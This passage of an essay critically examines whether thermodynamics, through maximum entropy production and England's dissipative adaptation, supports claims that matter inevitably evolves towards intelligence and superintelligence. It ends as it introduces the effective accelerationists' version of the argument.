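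A milder version of his argument has held up better. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) ("Superintelligence runs up against the physical world") reports an estimate by Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, that laboratories get about 35% of the possible research value from their GPUs. Fully automated researchers might raise that to 90%, but this gain could happen only once, and progress would then have to wait again for more chips, power and buildings. Those shortages could delay superintelligence by years, but new factories and power stations can relieve them, whereas they could not relax any limit set by the second law.

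## Self-organisation and the claim that nature maximises entropy production

Premises 2 and 3 of the thermodynamic argument hold that ordered structures make entropy rise faster, and that nature favours such structures for this reason. The second law does not set how fast entropy rises, so both premises need other support. Since the 1920s, long before anyone applied such ideas to AI, ecologists and physicists have proposed principles that could provide it. Much of the evidence for these principles comes from self-organisation, in which order appears in a system without an outside plan.

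### Convection cells

The standard example is a thin layer of liquid warmed from below, which Henri Bénard studied around 1900. Suppose that water 5 millimetres deep fills the gap between two metal plates and that the lower plate is slightly warmer. Warm water is lighter than cold, so a blob that drifts upwards tends to go on rising. But friction slows it, and it loses heat to the water around it. Lord Rayleigh showed in 1916 that the outcome depends on a single number,

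Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ),

where ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is how much the liquid expands per degree, ν is its viscosity and κ is how quickly heat spreads through it. If Ra is below about 1,708, every small disturbance dies away and heat crosses the still water by conduction. Above this critical value disturbances grow, until the water circulates in regular rolls about as wide as the layer is deep. In this layer, at room temperature, a difference of one degree is enough. A layer twice as deep would need only an eighth of a degree.

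The rolls are an example of what Prigogine called dissipative structures. He used the term for order that appears once a system's near-equilibrium behaviour becomes unstable, as Marsh explains in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022). Chemical mixtures can similarly form spots or stripes as reactions produce substances and diffusion spreads them.

With the plates two degrees apart, the rolling water carries roughly 1.7 times as much heat as still water would, and entropy production rises in proportion. Premise 2 is therefore true of this experiment.

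It is true because the plates stay at constant temperatures. Suppose instead that an electric heater supplies a constant 400 watts per square metre to the lower plate. Carrying this heat away through still water would take a temperature difference of about 3.3 degrees, but with rolls it takes only about two. The rolls therefore *reduce* the entropy produced within the water. All 400 watts still end up in the room, so the rolls don't change total entropy production, including the heater's. Whether structure speeds up entropy production depends on what the surroundings keep constant, and premise 2 leaves this out.

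### Four proposed principles

Prigogine himself proved a principle that counts against premise 3. Close to equilibrium, flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, so doubling a small temperature difference doubles the heat flow. Each flow produces entropy at a rate equal to the flow multiplied by its force. Prigogine showed that under these conditions, if some of the forces stay constant, the system settles into the steady state with the least entropy production.

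In a simple example, a hot block, a middle block and a cold block sit in a row, joined by two identical bars. The hot and cold blocks keep constant temperatures, so the total force between them, which for heat is the difference in 1/T, stays at 10 units. Each bar carries one unit of heat per unit of force. If the force is 6 units across the hot-side bar and 4 across the cold-side bar, entropy production is 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52. More heat enters the middle block than leaves it, so it warms up until the force is 5 units across each bar. Entropy production is then 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 50, which is the minimum.

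The theorem fails far from equilibrium. In *Large Interconnected Thermodynamic Systems Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, Ray and Boyd (2025) modelled a system in which outside energy drives a cycle of three states, much as in a laser. When the system was pumped strongly, its steady state produced entropy at well over the minimum rate.

According to the maximum entropy production principle, a driven system with enough freedom settles into the steady state that produces entropy fastest. Its best-known success is a climate model that Garth Paltridge published in 1975, which Singh and O'Neill (2021) review in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*. Paltridge divided the Earth into ten boxes from pole to pole. Conservation of energy didn't determine how much heat the winds and oceans carry between boxes, so he chose the amounts that maximised entropy production, and the results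 were realistic.

The planetary scientist Ralph Lorenz explains the idea in *The Lucky Engine* (2025) with two boxes, one for low latitudes, which absorb 300 watts per square metre, and one for high latitudes, which absorb 170. If no heat moves between the boxes, heat transport produces no entropy. It also produces none if 65 watts per square metre move, because the boxes then reach the same temperature. Entropy production peaks at about 32 watts per square metre, close to the Earth's actual heat transport. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2001 that Mars and Saturn's moon Titan also seemed to be near their maxima. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) extends the principle to the birth and evolution of life.

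The maximum power principle began with Alfred Lotka's 1922 argument that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more energy, as long as unused energy is available. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton extended this to many non-living systems in 1955. The principle differs slightly from maximising entropy production, because power here means useful output, and a bonfire produces plenty of entropy but no useful power. Capturing more energy usually increases both.

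The ecologists Eric Schneider and James Kay went furthest, claiming in the 1990s that life exists to degrade gradients, meaning differences in temperature, pressure or chemical make-up that could drive a flow. Read charitably, this means that gradients cause life to arise, and life then uses them up. Schneider and Kay cited aircraft measurements showing that mature forests were cooler than cleared land, and took this as a sign that forests degrade sunlight more thoroughly.

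Forests are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that nature maximises entropy production. Singh and O'Neill note that most of the Earth's entropy production comes from absorbing and emitting radiation. The contribution of a patch of ground therefore depends mainly on how much sunlight it absorbs. A forest absorbs more than pale sand, but lifeless black lava absorbs at least as much as a forest. Life also builds gradients, as when plants separate carbon from oxygen, which is where the free energy in coal came from.

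### How a minimum and a maximum can both hold

Prigogine's minimum and Paltridge's maximum are compatible because they answer different questions, as Bruers shows in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007). The three blocks illustrate the difference.

Prigogine fixes how well both bars conduct and lets the temperature of the middle block vary. Paltridge assumes that the flow is steady and asks how well one of the bars conducts. In his climate model, the hot-side bar corresponds to radiation, whose physics he knew, and the cold-side bar to winds and currents. If the cold-side bar conducts g times as well as the other, the steady flow is 10g/(1 + g), and the cold-side bar produces entropy at a rate of 100g/(1 + g)². This rate is low when g is very small, because hardly any heat flows, and when g is very large, because there is hardly any force across the bar.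 It peaks at g = 1, where it is 25.

This is the same state as before, with 5 units of force across each bar. It has the *least* total entropy production of any temperature the middle block could have, but the *greatest* entropy production in the cold-side bar of any conductivity that bar could have. Odum and Pinkerton's optimum has the same form. A battery delivers the most power to a device whose resistance equals the battery's, and wastes half the energy.

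Maximising total production gives a different answer again. The total for both bars is 100g/(1 + g), which rises towards 100 as g grows, so the maximum would need a perfect conductor. The claim that nature maximises entropy production is therefore not definite until someone specifies which part of the system it covers and what can vary. Published studies differ on this. According to *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014), several studies of the atmosphere count only the entropy that energy carries across boundaries, and some studies of crystals count what happens at the growing surface.

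### The search for a proof

Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle of maximum entropy production in 2003 and 2005 using a method from Edwin Jaynes, who treated statistical physics as reasoning from incomplete information. Dewar assigned probabilities to every microscopic path a system might follow, using the least biased probabilities that fit the known facts, such as average flows. He assumed that more paths lead to high entropy production than to low, which would make high production more likely.

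Bruers tested this on a model simple enough to solve. Near equilibrium, the number of paths *fell* as entropy production rose, so Dewar's 2003 argument led to Prigogine's minimum. The main derivation of 2005 has another problem, which is that it works only near equilibrium. It assumes that flows stay close to their average, but it also uses a theorem relating the probability of each flow to that of its reverse. A flow and its reverse can both be close to the average only if the average is near zero. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker made a similar objection in 2007, and Singh and O'Neill report that Dewar conceded it in 2009. Living things and computers are far from equilibrium, so this derivation can't support premise 3.

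Tyler Volk and Olivier Pauluis objected in 2010 that the principle treats all ways of producing entropy alike. In the atmosphere, processes involving water, such as evaporation and rainfall, dominate, and a principle that ignores this has little chance of predicting the winds. Singh and O'Neill, who call the principle's validity and usefulness "aspirational", add that some of its predictions fail. When applied to vertical heat flow, which accounts for most of the Earth's entropy production, it often gives impossible results, such as layers of air that destroy entropy. Paltridge's method also predicted almost no warming at the poles if carbon dioxide doubled.

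Dewar has since recast the principle as a method of inference. On this view, it gives the best guess about a system from limited knowledge, and a wrong guess means that the scientist left out a relevant constraint. The principle may then be a useful heuristic, but no observation could refute it. It also no longer supports premise 3, because a rule for inferring what matter will do doesn't cause matter to do it.

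John Ross, Alexandru Corlan and Stefan Müller rejected maximum entropy production even as a heuristic in 2012, using simple chemical and physical examples. They argued that the ordinary equations for such systems already determine what happens, leaving nothing for an extra principle to determine. Leonid Martyushev and Vladimir Seleznev replied in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2013) that the counterexamples lie outside the principle's scope. This defence is fair only if the scope was clear beforehand. Otherwise, defenders can add constraints afterwards to make any observed rate count as the maximum.

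Lorenz offers a more modest defence. An atmosphere can move heat in many ways, from large circulations to small eddies, and more combinations of these lie near maximum dissipation than far from it. An atmosphere that shifts among them will therefore usually be near the maximum. A system with only one way to move heat would reach the maximum only by luck. But his calculation gives every combination equal weight, and in a real atmosphere some may occur far more often than others. Lorenz himself says that the principle has "yet to find a secure footing".

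Ray and Boyd found the opposite tendency in random networks of up to 729 states. In the largest networks, steady states produced only slightly more entropy than the minimum, while randomly chosen distributions produced about twice the minimum. This is evidence against a universal tendency towards faster dissipation. But each of these networks has only one steady state, so the result doesn't show what happens when a system has several. In convection, water can stay still or circulate in rolls, and it settles into the more dissipative state. Bruers knew of no proof that this holds generally and doubted that it does.

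### A test with silver particles

The most direct recent evidence for maximum entropy production comes from *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026). Han and colleagues suspended silver flakes in alcohol and connected the liquid to a voltage source through a resistor. The electric field pulled the flakes into a chain between two electrodes, and the current rose sharply. Because the resistor limits the current, they could calculate the maximum dissipation in advance, which avoided redefining it later. In 21 runs in which a chain formed, the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum.

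This circuit works like the three blocks, with the resistor as the hot-side bar and the silver as the cold-side bar. The flakes did not stop where their own entropy production peaked. They went on conducting better until the resistor was producing nearly all the heat. The result therefore favours a maximum for the whole circuit, not for the structure that organised itself. (One sample made with silver nanowires did stay at its own peak, for about an hour.)

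Han and colleagues then connected two samples side by side. In 14 of 15 runs, only one sample ended up with a working chain, because that chain lowered the voltage across both and left too little for the other to build its own. They see this as a physical form of natural selection in which the path that dissipates most survives.

Ordinary feedback explains the result just as well. A constant voltage drives more current through a better conductor, so anything that makes the chain conduct better also raises dissipation. If the supply delivered a constant current instead, a chain would lower dissipation, because the heat produced is the current squared times the resistance, which the chain reduces. The effect also depends on the voltage being high enough. Below about 40 volts, the flakes sank without forming a chain.

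Han and colleagues extend their argument from these experiments to the future of civilisation. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, and a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output. They write that climbing this scale is "not optional or cultural", and that humanity, if it survives its present phase, will inevitably reach Type I within 200 to 500 years. Their evidence is an analogy with the silver and a curve fitted to about two centuries of energy use. The curve reaches Type I around the year 2600, which is later than their predicted range. They also concede that such estimates are "probable but not definite", which is much weaker than "inevitably".

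*External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life* (2026) likewise applies the principle of maximum entropy production to human energy use. It estimates that people produce more than two thousand times as much entropy outside their bodies as inside. World energy use is about 20 trillion watts, or 2,500 watts per person, and a human body uses about 100 watts, so the ratio for energy is only about 25. Both ratios describe what people do with energy, and neither shows that physics required people to exist.

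### Does self-organisation climb?

Even if driven matter always settled into the pattern that dissipates most, the argument for AI would still depend on those patterns leading to more elaborate ones, and most don't. A convection cell can run for a million years without becoming anything else. More heat makes the rolls wobble and then break up into turbulence, which is more intricate, but no trace of these patterns remains in the water after the heat stops.

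Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, makes this point although he defends a link between life and entropy production. Hurricanes and convection cells "do not accumulate information", he writes, and hurricanes form under the same conditions now as a billion years ago. He considers the hypothesis that the universe's entropy production tends to increase and finds it "wanting". On his account, production was greatest a tiny fraction of a second after the Big Bang and peaked again 9 to 11 billion years ago, when giant black holes were forming, and brains played no part in either peak. He therefore limits the hypothesis to living things, whose entropy production he expects to rise as they evolve ways to reach new sources of energy. He mentions AI only speculatively, as a later user of such sources.

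Living things can build on earlier successes because they have heredity, which means that offspring resemble their parents, including in features that arose by chance. Evolution by natural selection also needs variation (offspring differ a little) and selection (some variants leave more descendants because of those differences). Flames produce more flames but have no heredity, so a candle lit from a forest fire burns like any other candle.

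Keeping each improvement greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose a useful structure needs ten changes, each with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any trial. It would take about 10³⁰ trials for all ten to appear together, but ten thousand are enough on average if each change is kept once it appears. Copying must also be accurate enough that errors don't destroy old improvements faster than selection can preserve them. A steady flow of energy can power this process, but it doesn't provide the copying.

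Han and colleagues list variation, competition, persistence and selection among the features of their silver chains, but not heredity. When they shook up used samples and ran them again, they noticed no difference from fresh ones in how long the chains took to form. Earlier work on similar suspensions reported a "training effect", but a change within one sample is not inheritance unless the sample passes it on to others. *The Driving Force of Natural Selection* (2025) also treats selection as occurring whenever physical systems take the fastest paths to higher entropy. Selection in this sense means that a system takes one path rather than another, which can happen without anything being copied.

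Prigogine gave a better answer in a textbook with Dilip Kondepudi, which Marsh quotes. They describe how a new chemical can destabilise a driven mixture and push it into a new state. If that state produces further new chemicals, the process can repeat, and they call it a general process "whose most spectacular manifestation is the evolution of life". This is a reasonable account of how chemistry might have become biology by small steps. But the process continues only if new chemicals help to make more of themselves, so that they persist and can change further. That is already a simple form of heredity. It depends on particular molecules, so warm water between two plates will never develop it, however much heat passes through.

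The argument that pattern formation leads to minds therefore fails where it needs heredity, and adding heredity only partly fixes it, because evolution can favour simplicity. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory let a virus's genetic material copy itself in test tubes that supplied everything it needed. After 74 transfers to fresh tubes, it had lost 83% of its length because shorter molecules copied faster. Lineweaver notes that parasites often evolve to be simpler too. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and sometimes the best way to do that is to dissipate very little energy. A bacterial spore, for example, can survive for years with almost no metabolism.

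## Dissipative adaptation: what was derived and what was not

Jeremy England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the most rigorous attempt to show that driven matter favours dissipation. He looked for a tendency that would operate even without heredity. His hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, is that driven matter tends towards states whose formation reliably absorbed and dissipated a lot of work. Hof and the effective accelerationists both cite him. His two main results are the minimum heat that anything must release when it copies itself and a formula that compares how likely two possible futures are. Both rest on the Crooks relation, an exact theorem that is also the source of Hof's "raffle tickets".

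### The Crooks relation

Imagine filming a few molecules in water and playing the film backwards. The laws of mechanics allow the reversed motion as well as the original, but one of them usually happens far more often. In 1999 Gavin Crooks worked out how much more often. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat the system releases along the path, and each probability assumes that the system is already at the start of that path. The quantity kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion. A path that releases 5 kT of heat is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as its reverse.

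When nothing drives the system, the relation follows from how it behaves at equilibrium. Suppose state i has 5 kT more energy than state j. At equilibrium the system is in j 148 times as often as in i, yet it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. A system in i must therefore be 148 times as likely to move to j as a system in j is to move to i. These likelihoods depend only on the states, so the ratio is the same far from equilibrium. Crooks showed that the relation also holds when something outside the system, such as light or shaking, drives it, provided the drive runs backwards for the reversed path.

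The Crooks relation compares a path with its own reverse, whereas Hof's raffle tickets require comparing two different futures. Suppose a molecule in state A can change to B, releasing 2 kT of heat, or to C, releasing 10 kT. It changes to B about once a second and to C about once every thousand seconds. The relation then sets the time to return to A at about 7 seconds from B and about 250 days from C. Every path obeys the relation, but the molecule is a thousand times as likely to go first to B, which releases less heat.

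The molecule keeps returning from B, so it eventually reaches C. It will then spend most of its time there, because C has the lowest energy. With these rates, this takes a few hours. With a higher barrier in front of C, like the one that preserves diamonds, it could take longer than the age of the Earth, but the outcome would be the same. This is ordinary equilibrium thermodynamics, with no drive involved.

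### The heat cost of making a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the Crooks relation to macrostates. Let I be "one healthy bacterium in broth" and II be "two healthy bacteria in broth". P(I→II) is the probability that a system prepared in I will be in II one division time later, and P(II→I) is the probability that it will then go back in the same length of time. Averaging the Crooks relation over all the paths from I to II gives

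P(II→I) / P(I→II) = ⟨exp(−Δs)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average and Δs is the total entropy a path produces, in units of k. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

⟨Δs⟩ ≥ ln[P(I→II) / P(II→I)].

The ordinary second law requires only that the average entropy produced is not negative. England's inequality sets a higher minimum for changes that are unlikely to reverse. If a change is e⁵⁰ times as likely as its reversal, it must produce at least 50 units of entropy on average.

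England then considered a population of replicators, meaning things that copy themselves. Suppose that each one makes a copy at rate g, and that each new copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from at rate δ. The ratio of the two probabilities is then g/δ, so

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ), or equivalently g ≤ δ exp(Δs).

A replicator that produces more entropy therefore has a higher upper limit on its growth rate, but it may not reach that limit. Falling apart more easily also raises the limit, because it increases δ. England points out that one strategy for success is to be "simpler in construction and more prone to spontaneous degradation". This counts against premise 4 of the thermodynamic argument, which ranks more complex structures higher.

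His first example is an RNA molecule that copies itself by forming a single chemical bond and doubles its numbers in about an hour. A bond in RNA survives in water for about four years. Using these two times for 1/g and 1/δ, England calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. Experiments suggest that it releases about 10, so the molecule operates close to the limit. A bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply. DNA could therefore not copy itself in this way at the same speed. England finds this intriguing because other evidence already suggested that RNA copied itself before DNA did. (Living cells copy DNA at about a thousand base pairs a second, but they use an enzyme clamped to the strand, and the enzyme would speed up the reverse reaction too.)

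His second example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which link the parts of its proteins. At its fastest, it divides about every 20 minutes and releases about 220 kT of heat per peptide bond. To find the minimum heat that division must release, England needed an upper limit on the probability that a bacterium turns back into broth. He reasoned that this is less likely than all its peptide bonds breaking by themselves. A peptide bond lasts about 600 years, so its chance of breaking in a given minute is about one in 300 million, and more than a billion of them would have to break. Meanwhile, the other bacterium produced by the division would go on to divide, so one of its daughters would have to fall apart as well.

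These estimates put the probability of the reversal at no more than about exp(−6.7 × 10¹⁰), which requires at least 42 units of entropy per peptide bond. Arranging loose amino acids into proteins lowers the system's own entropy by at most another 10 units per bond. *E. coli* therefore releases roughly four to five times the minimum heat. (In a 2012 preprint, England had put the first figure at 75 instead of 42, which made the bacterium look closer to the limit.)

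This does not explain where bacteria come from, because macrostate I already contains one. England also accepts that his inequality does not rule out *E. coli* growing dramatically faster while releasing the same heat. The slow steps in building proteins probably limit its growth much more than the inequality does. The sealed container of broth is also not a driven system. It is moving toward equilibrium, and England expects all the bacteria in it to starve and disintegrate by the time it gets there.

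### Growth and decay in real replicators

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle largely approved of the physics. In *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), he derived England's inequality again from deterministic mechanics, without England's random forces, and found a similar relation that also holds in quantum mechanics. His derivation assumes that the parts of each macrostate settle quickly compared with the time the whole change takes. He could not see the physical meaning of averaging in only one direction, from I to II, and he wrote that the biological discussion "does of course deserve further scrutiny".

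The weak point in England's derivation is the step from macrostates to growth rates. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, proved that no replicator can have both of the fixed rates in England's formula, g for copying and δ for reverting to the original ingredients.

Suppose that a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A. In copying, X and A become two Xs, and in the reverse reaction, which Kolchinsky calls uncopying, two Xs become X and A. X can also form from A spontaneously, and it can decay into A by itself. Copying and spontaneous formation both turn one A into one X, so they change the free energy by the same amount. Thermodynamics therefore requires that

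copying rate / uncopying rate = spontaneous formation rate / decay rate.

If copying is a million times as fast as spontaneous formation, uncopying must be a million times as fast as decay. By definition, a replicator forms much faster by copying than spontaneously, so it must return to its ingredients almost entirely by uncopying. Uncopying requires two Xs to meet, so each X's risk of being uncopied rises with the number of other Xs, and there is no constant δ to put into the formula.

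Real replicators often die at a steady rate, but they turn into something other than their ingredients. When water breaks a bond in RNA, it leaves a waste product that the copying reaction cannot use. England used the rate of this breakdown in place of the rate at which copying reverses, assuming that reversal is slower. Kolchinsky notes that reversal can be much faster. When pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, is plentiful, reversal can take as little as a minute per unit of RNA, compared with about four years for breakdown by water.

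For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky replaced the imagined disintegration with the bacteria's actual death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. The formula then requires each division to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, and the cell produces about 330 billion. The inequality holds, but we learn nothing about the bacterium from it, because splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, produces about 20 units.

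Kolchinsky's proof uses England's inequality for macrostates and leaves it intact, but shows that there is no general link between how much a replicator dissipates and how fast it grows or how long it lasts. Other work, including *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*, has used England's approach to compare types of replicator by their minimum entropy production. Any such comparison needs to distinguish true reversal from ordinary death.

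### A formula for comparing two futures

The self-copying result concerned one change and its reversal. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took on the harder question of which of two changes is more likely. Their system starts in macrostate I and may later be in II or III. They wrote the averaged Crooks relation for each change and divided one by the other. With some approximations, this gives

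ln[P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. The four terms are:

- S, the size of the final macrostate, measured by the logarithm of its number of microscopic arrangements. A larger macrostate is more likely. In a later version of the formula, lower energy plays this part.
- R, the logarithm of the probability of returning to I in the same length of time. It measures kinetic access, because a low barrier makes a journey faster in both directions.
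- Ψ, the average heat released on the way, in units of kT.
- Φ, a deduction for fluctuations in that heat.

The deduction can be large. If every path to II releases exactly 5 kT, Ψ − Φ is 5, which multiplies the odds of II by 148. If instead half the paths release 10 kT and the other half release nothing, the average is still 5 kT, but Ψ − Φ is only about 0.7, which multiplies the odds by 2. If a drive keeps pushing a system through a cycle that ends where it began, Φ cancels Ψ completely, so the heat from the cycle doesn't change the odds, however much energy the cycle uses.

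The idea behind dissipative adaptation is that energy can carry a system over a barrier and then leave as heat, so it is no longer available to carry the system back. Different arrangements of the same particles absorb different amounts of energy from a given drive, much as a child's swing takes more energy from pushes that match its natural rhythm. An arrangement that happens to absorb more is more likely to undergo a change that it can't easily undo. After many such changes, the system may look designed for that drive.

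Whether this happens depends on the other two terms. Perunov and colleagues concede that calculating the return probabilities would require knowing every transition rate in the system, and that with this knowledge one could simply simulate the system instead. They therefore imagine dividing the possible outcomes into groups of equal size and equal kinetic access. Within such a group, the more likely outcomes must have a higher Ψ − Φ, because no other term varies.

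That part is algebra, but the physical claim is that a system with many particles has so many equally accessible outcomes, and they differ so much in the heat they release, that the heat released will determine which one occurs. England himself has called equal access a "speculative hypothesis" that researchers need to test in particular systems. An anonymous referee quoted by Marsh made the same point about paths. A path that absorbs work may be favoured over its own reverse without being favoured over a completely different path from the same starting point.

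Perunov and colleagues also argue that to dissipate reliably in the formula's sense, a structure must keep using the energy it absorbs to change irreversibly, but a change of shape may ruin its ability to absorb energy. Copying avoids this problem because the system as a whole changes while the useful pattern survives. They suggest that this may be why the most striking examples of adaptation are alive. They write that for replicators, the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts "become one and the same". If so, thermodynamics doesn't add a second force that pushes living things towards greater complexity or intelligence.

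### A particle with two ways to jump

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the heat term with a single particle and three resting places in a row. The particle starts in the middle, at place 2. All three places have energy zero, and a barrier, here assumed to be 10 kT high, separates each from the next. The particle crosses a barrier of height B at a rate of r exp(−B/kT), where r is a constant for that pair of places. With no drive, the particle is equally likely to jump left to place 1 or right to place 3.

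Now let an outside force raise and lower the energy of place 1 by 5 kT, many times between jumps, and let the barrier beside it rise and fall in step. Seen from place 1, the barrier is always 10 kT high, so the particle would return from place 1 exactly as fast as from place 3. This makes kinetic access equal. Seen from place 2, the left barrier varies between 5 and 15 kT, while the right barrier stays at 10 kT. When the left barrier is lowest, the ratio of the leftward rate to the rightward rate is

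exp(−5) / exp(−10) = e⁵ ≈ 148.

Averaged over a whole cycle of the drive, the ratio is about 27.

The four-term formula gives the same answers. When the left barrier is lowest, place 1 has an energy of −5 kT, so a jump to the left releases 5 kT of heat, and e⁵ is 148. A jump to the right releases none. Over a whole cycle, leftward jumps release about 4.5 kT on average. Subtracting about 1.2 for fluctuations leaves 3.3, and e³·³ is about 27.

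The result changes if access is unequal. If r is 1,000 times larger between places 2 and 3 than between places 1 and 2, the odds favour a jump to the right by about 7 to 1 even when the left barrier is lowest, and by about 37 to 1 on average. Each jump releases the same heat as before and still satisfies the Crooks relation. But kinetic access now contributes ln 1,000, or 6.9, in favour of the right, which is more than heat contributes. Lowering the right barrier by 6.9 kT would have the same effect. This energy is roughly the strength of one hydrogen bond, so differences of this size are common in chemistry.

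A defender of dissipative adaptation could reply that kinetic access only causes a delay, and in this model that is correct. The particle also returns from place 3 a thousand times faster, so after about seventy jumps back and forth it will typically have reached place 1, where it eventually spends 93% of its time.

The reply is less convincing for larger systems. Even twenty particles joined by springs can form about 10³⁹ different networks. At a billion networks a second, going through them all would take about two trillion times the age of the universe, so which networks the system can reach quickly may matter far more than which are most probable in the long run. In driven systems, barriers can also change those long-run probabilities. Landauer pointed out in 1975 that heating part of the slope between two valleys changes how much time a particle spends in each. The particle crosses the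 heated stretch only briefly, so comparing only the two valleys would miss the cause.

### Simulations of dissipative adaptation

The twenty particles come from a simulation designed to test whether dissipative adaptation can occur at all. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, placed the particles along a line in a thick fluid and let springs form and break between them at random. An outside force shook one particle at a fixed frequency. Each network of springs has its own natural frequencies, so some networks absorb much more energy from the shaking than others.

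In the main version, a stretched spring was *less* likely to break. Across a wide range of drive frequencies, the networks that formed under shaking had unusually many natural frequencies at or near that of the drive, and they dissipated more energy than random networks did. Changes that raised the rate of dissipation were also harder to reverse than changes that lowered it, and they absorbed more extra work as they happened. Dissipative adaptation predicts all of these results.

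Kachman and colleagues then reversed the rule, so that stretching made a spring *more* likely to break. Networks that resonated with the drive now broke apart, and the surviving networks dissipated less than random ones. The researchers describe the survivors as "shattered" remnants of structures that had absorbed a lot of work, but still count this as dissipative adaptation because that history of absorbing work explains the survivors' form.

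This is a reasonable use of the term, but it means dissipative adaptation can't support premise 3. The premise requires nature to favour structures that *go on* raising entropy faster, and in this simulation a small change in the rules produced the opposite. Kachman and colleagues acknowledge that the rule behind their main result is unusual at the scale of molecules, where one would expect a strained bond to break sooner. The simulation shows that a drive can tune matter to itself, and that the outcome depends on how the parts hold together.

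Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment*, simulated a network of chemicals with randomly chosen reactions. The surroundings could drive these reactions strongly only at certain rare combinations of concentrations. Over long periods, the network was biased towards states in which the driving was extreme. This is evidence that a chemical mixture can reach unusual states without natural selection.

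A chemical mixture settling into a rare state isn't evidence that it will go on to evolve. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation": the gradual fitting of replicators to a niche by natural selection, and the immediate response of a physical system to changing conditions. The article expresses doubt that the two can be kept apart after Horowitz and England's work. But unless the mixture also has heredity, it has adapted only in the physical sense.

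### Experiments, efficiency and a different predictor

Experiments have produced some suggestive cases. Perunov and colleagues mention a 2013 study in which tiny silver rods assembled under light of different colours and came to resonate at its frequency. In 2018 Wilhelm Huck's group in the Netherlands made fibrils that grew and then split in two. The fibrils consisted of droplets containing FtsZ, a protein bacteria use to divide, and GTP, a molecule that supplies it with energy. The group presented this as dissipative adaptation. The lifelike behaviour is impressive for a fairly simple mixture, but the key ingredient was a protein that evolution had already shaped for cell division. The fibrils also didn't pass on variations for selection to act on.

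Dissipating more doesn't reliably make living systems work better either. Also in 2018, the physicists Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes studied models of molecular motors, biological clocks and the way cells adjust their senses to a constant signal, and found that more dissipation made each perform worse in some conditions. They attributed this to kinetic factors that dissipation doesn't determine, such as the general speed of a reaction. These factors are the same forwards and backwards in time. Similarly, revving a car engine in neutral burns more fuel without moving the car. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* uses simulations to look for the conditions under which efficient processes emerge, meaning ones that waste less energy for a given result.

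England's later work used a predictor other than dissipation. *Low rattling* (Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, 2021), on which England was senior author, proposes that driven systems tend towards arrangements with little "rattling", in which the drive moves them about less randomly. In its formula, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(−γR), where R measures the arrangement's rattling and γ is a constant for the system.

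Suppose the drive disturbs arrangement A once an hour and arrangement B once a minute, and after each disturbance the system is equally likely to land in either. The system will spend sixty times as long in A as in B. According to Northwestern Engineering (2021), the theory applies to matter whose motion is messy enough for this kind of random search to be a fair approximation.

Chvykov and colleagues tested the idea on "smarticles", small robots that flap their arms in a repeating pattern and move by pushing against one another. Three of them inside a ring repeatedly settled into orderly, repeating patterns of movement, and they spent the most time in arrangements with low rattling, as the formula predicts. This is real self-organisation under a drive, and the researchers could predict it without knowing which arrangements dissipated most.

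Low rattling also explains the results for the twenty particles and their springs. Networks that resonated with the drive lasted longest when stretching protected the springs, but non-resonant networks lasted longest when stretching broke them. Dissipation rose in the first case and fell in the second, yet in both the system ended up in arrangements that the drive rarely disrupted. Such arrangements can be simple. Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate hardly moves, and it stays there because the vibration barely disturbs it.

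## From dissipation to intelligence: the effective accelerationist argument

Effective accelerationists treat dissipative adaptation as the start of a chain that leads from driven matter to superintelligence. Two of the movement's founders, who use the names beff and bayeslord, set out this chain in their *Notes*. Beff is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he ran the X account Based Beff Jezos.

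### The chain and its debt to Nick Land

The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, which Verdon and bayeslord interpret as a general bias towards matter that captures and dissipates more energy. On their account, life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of dissipative adaptation.

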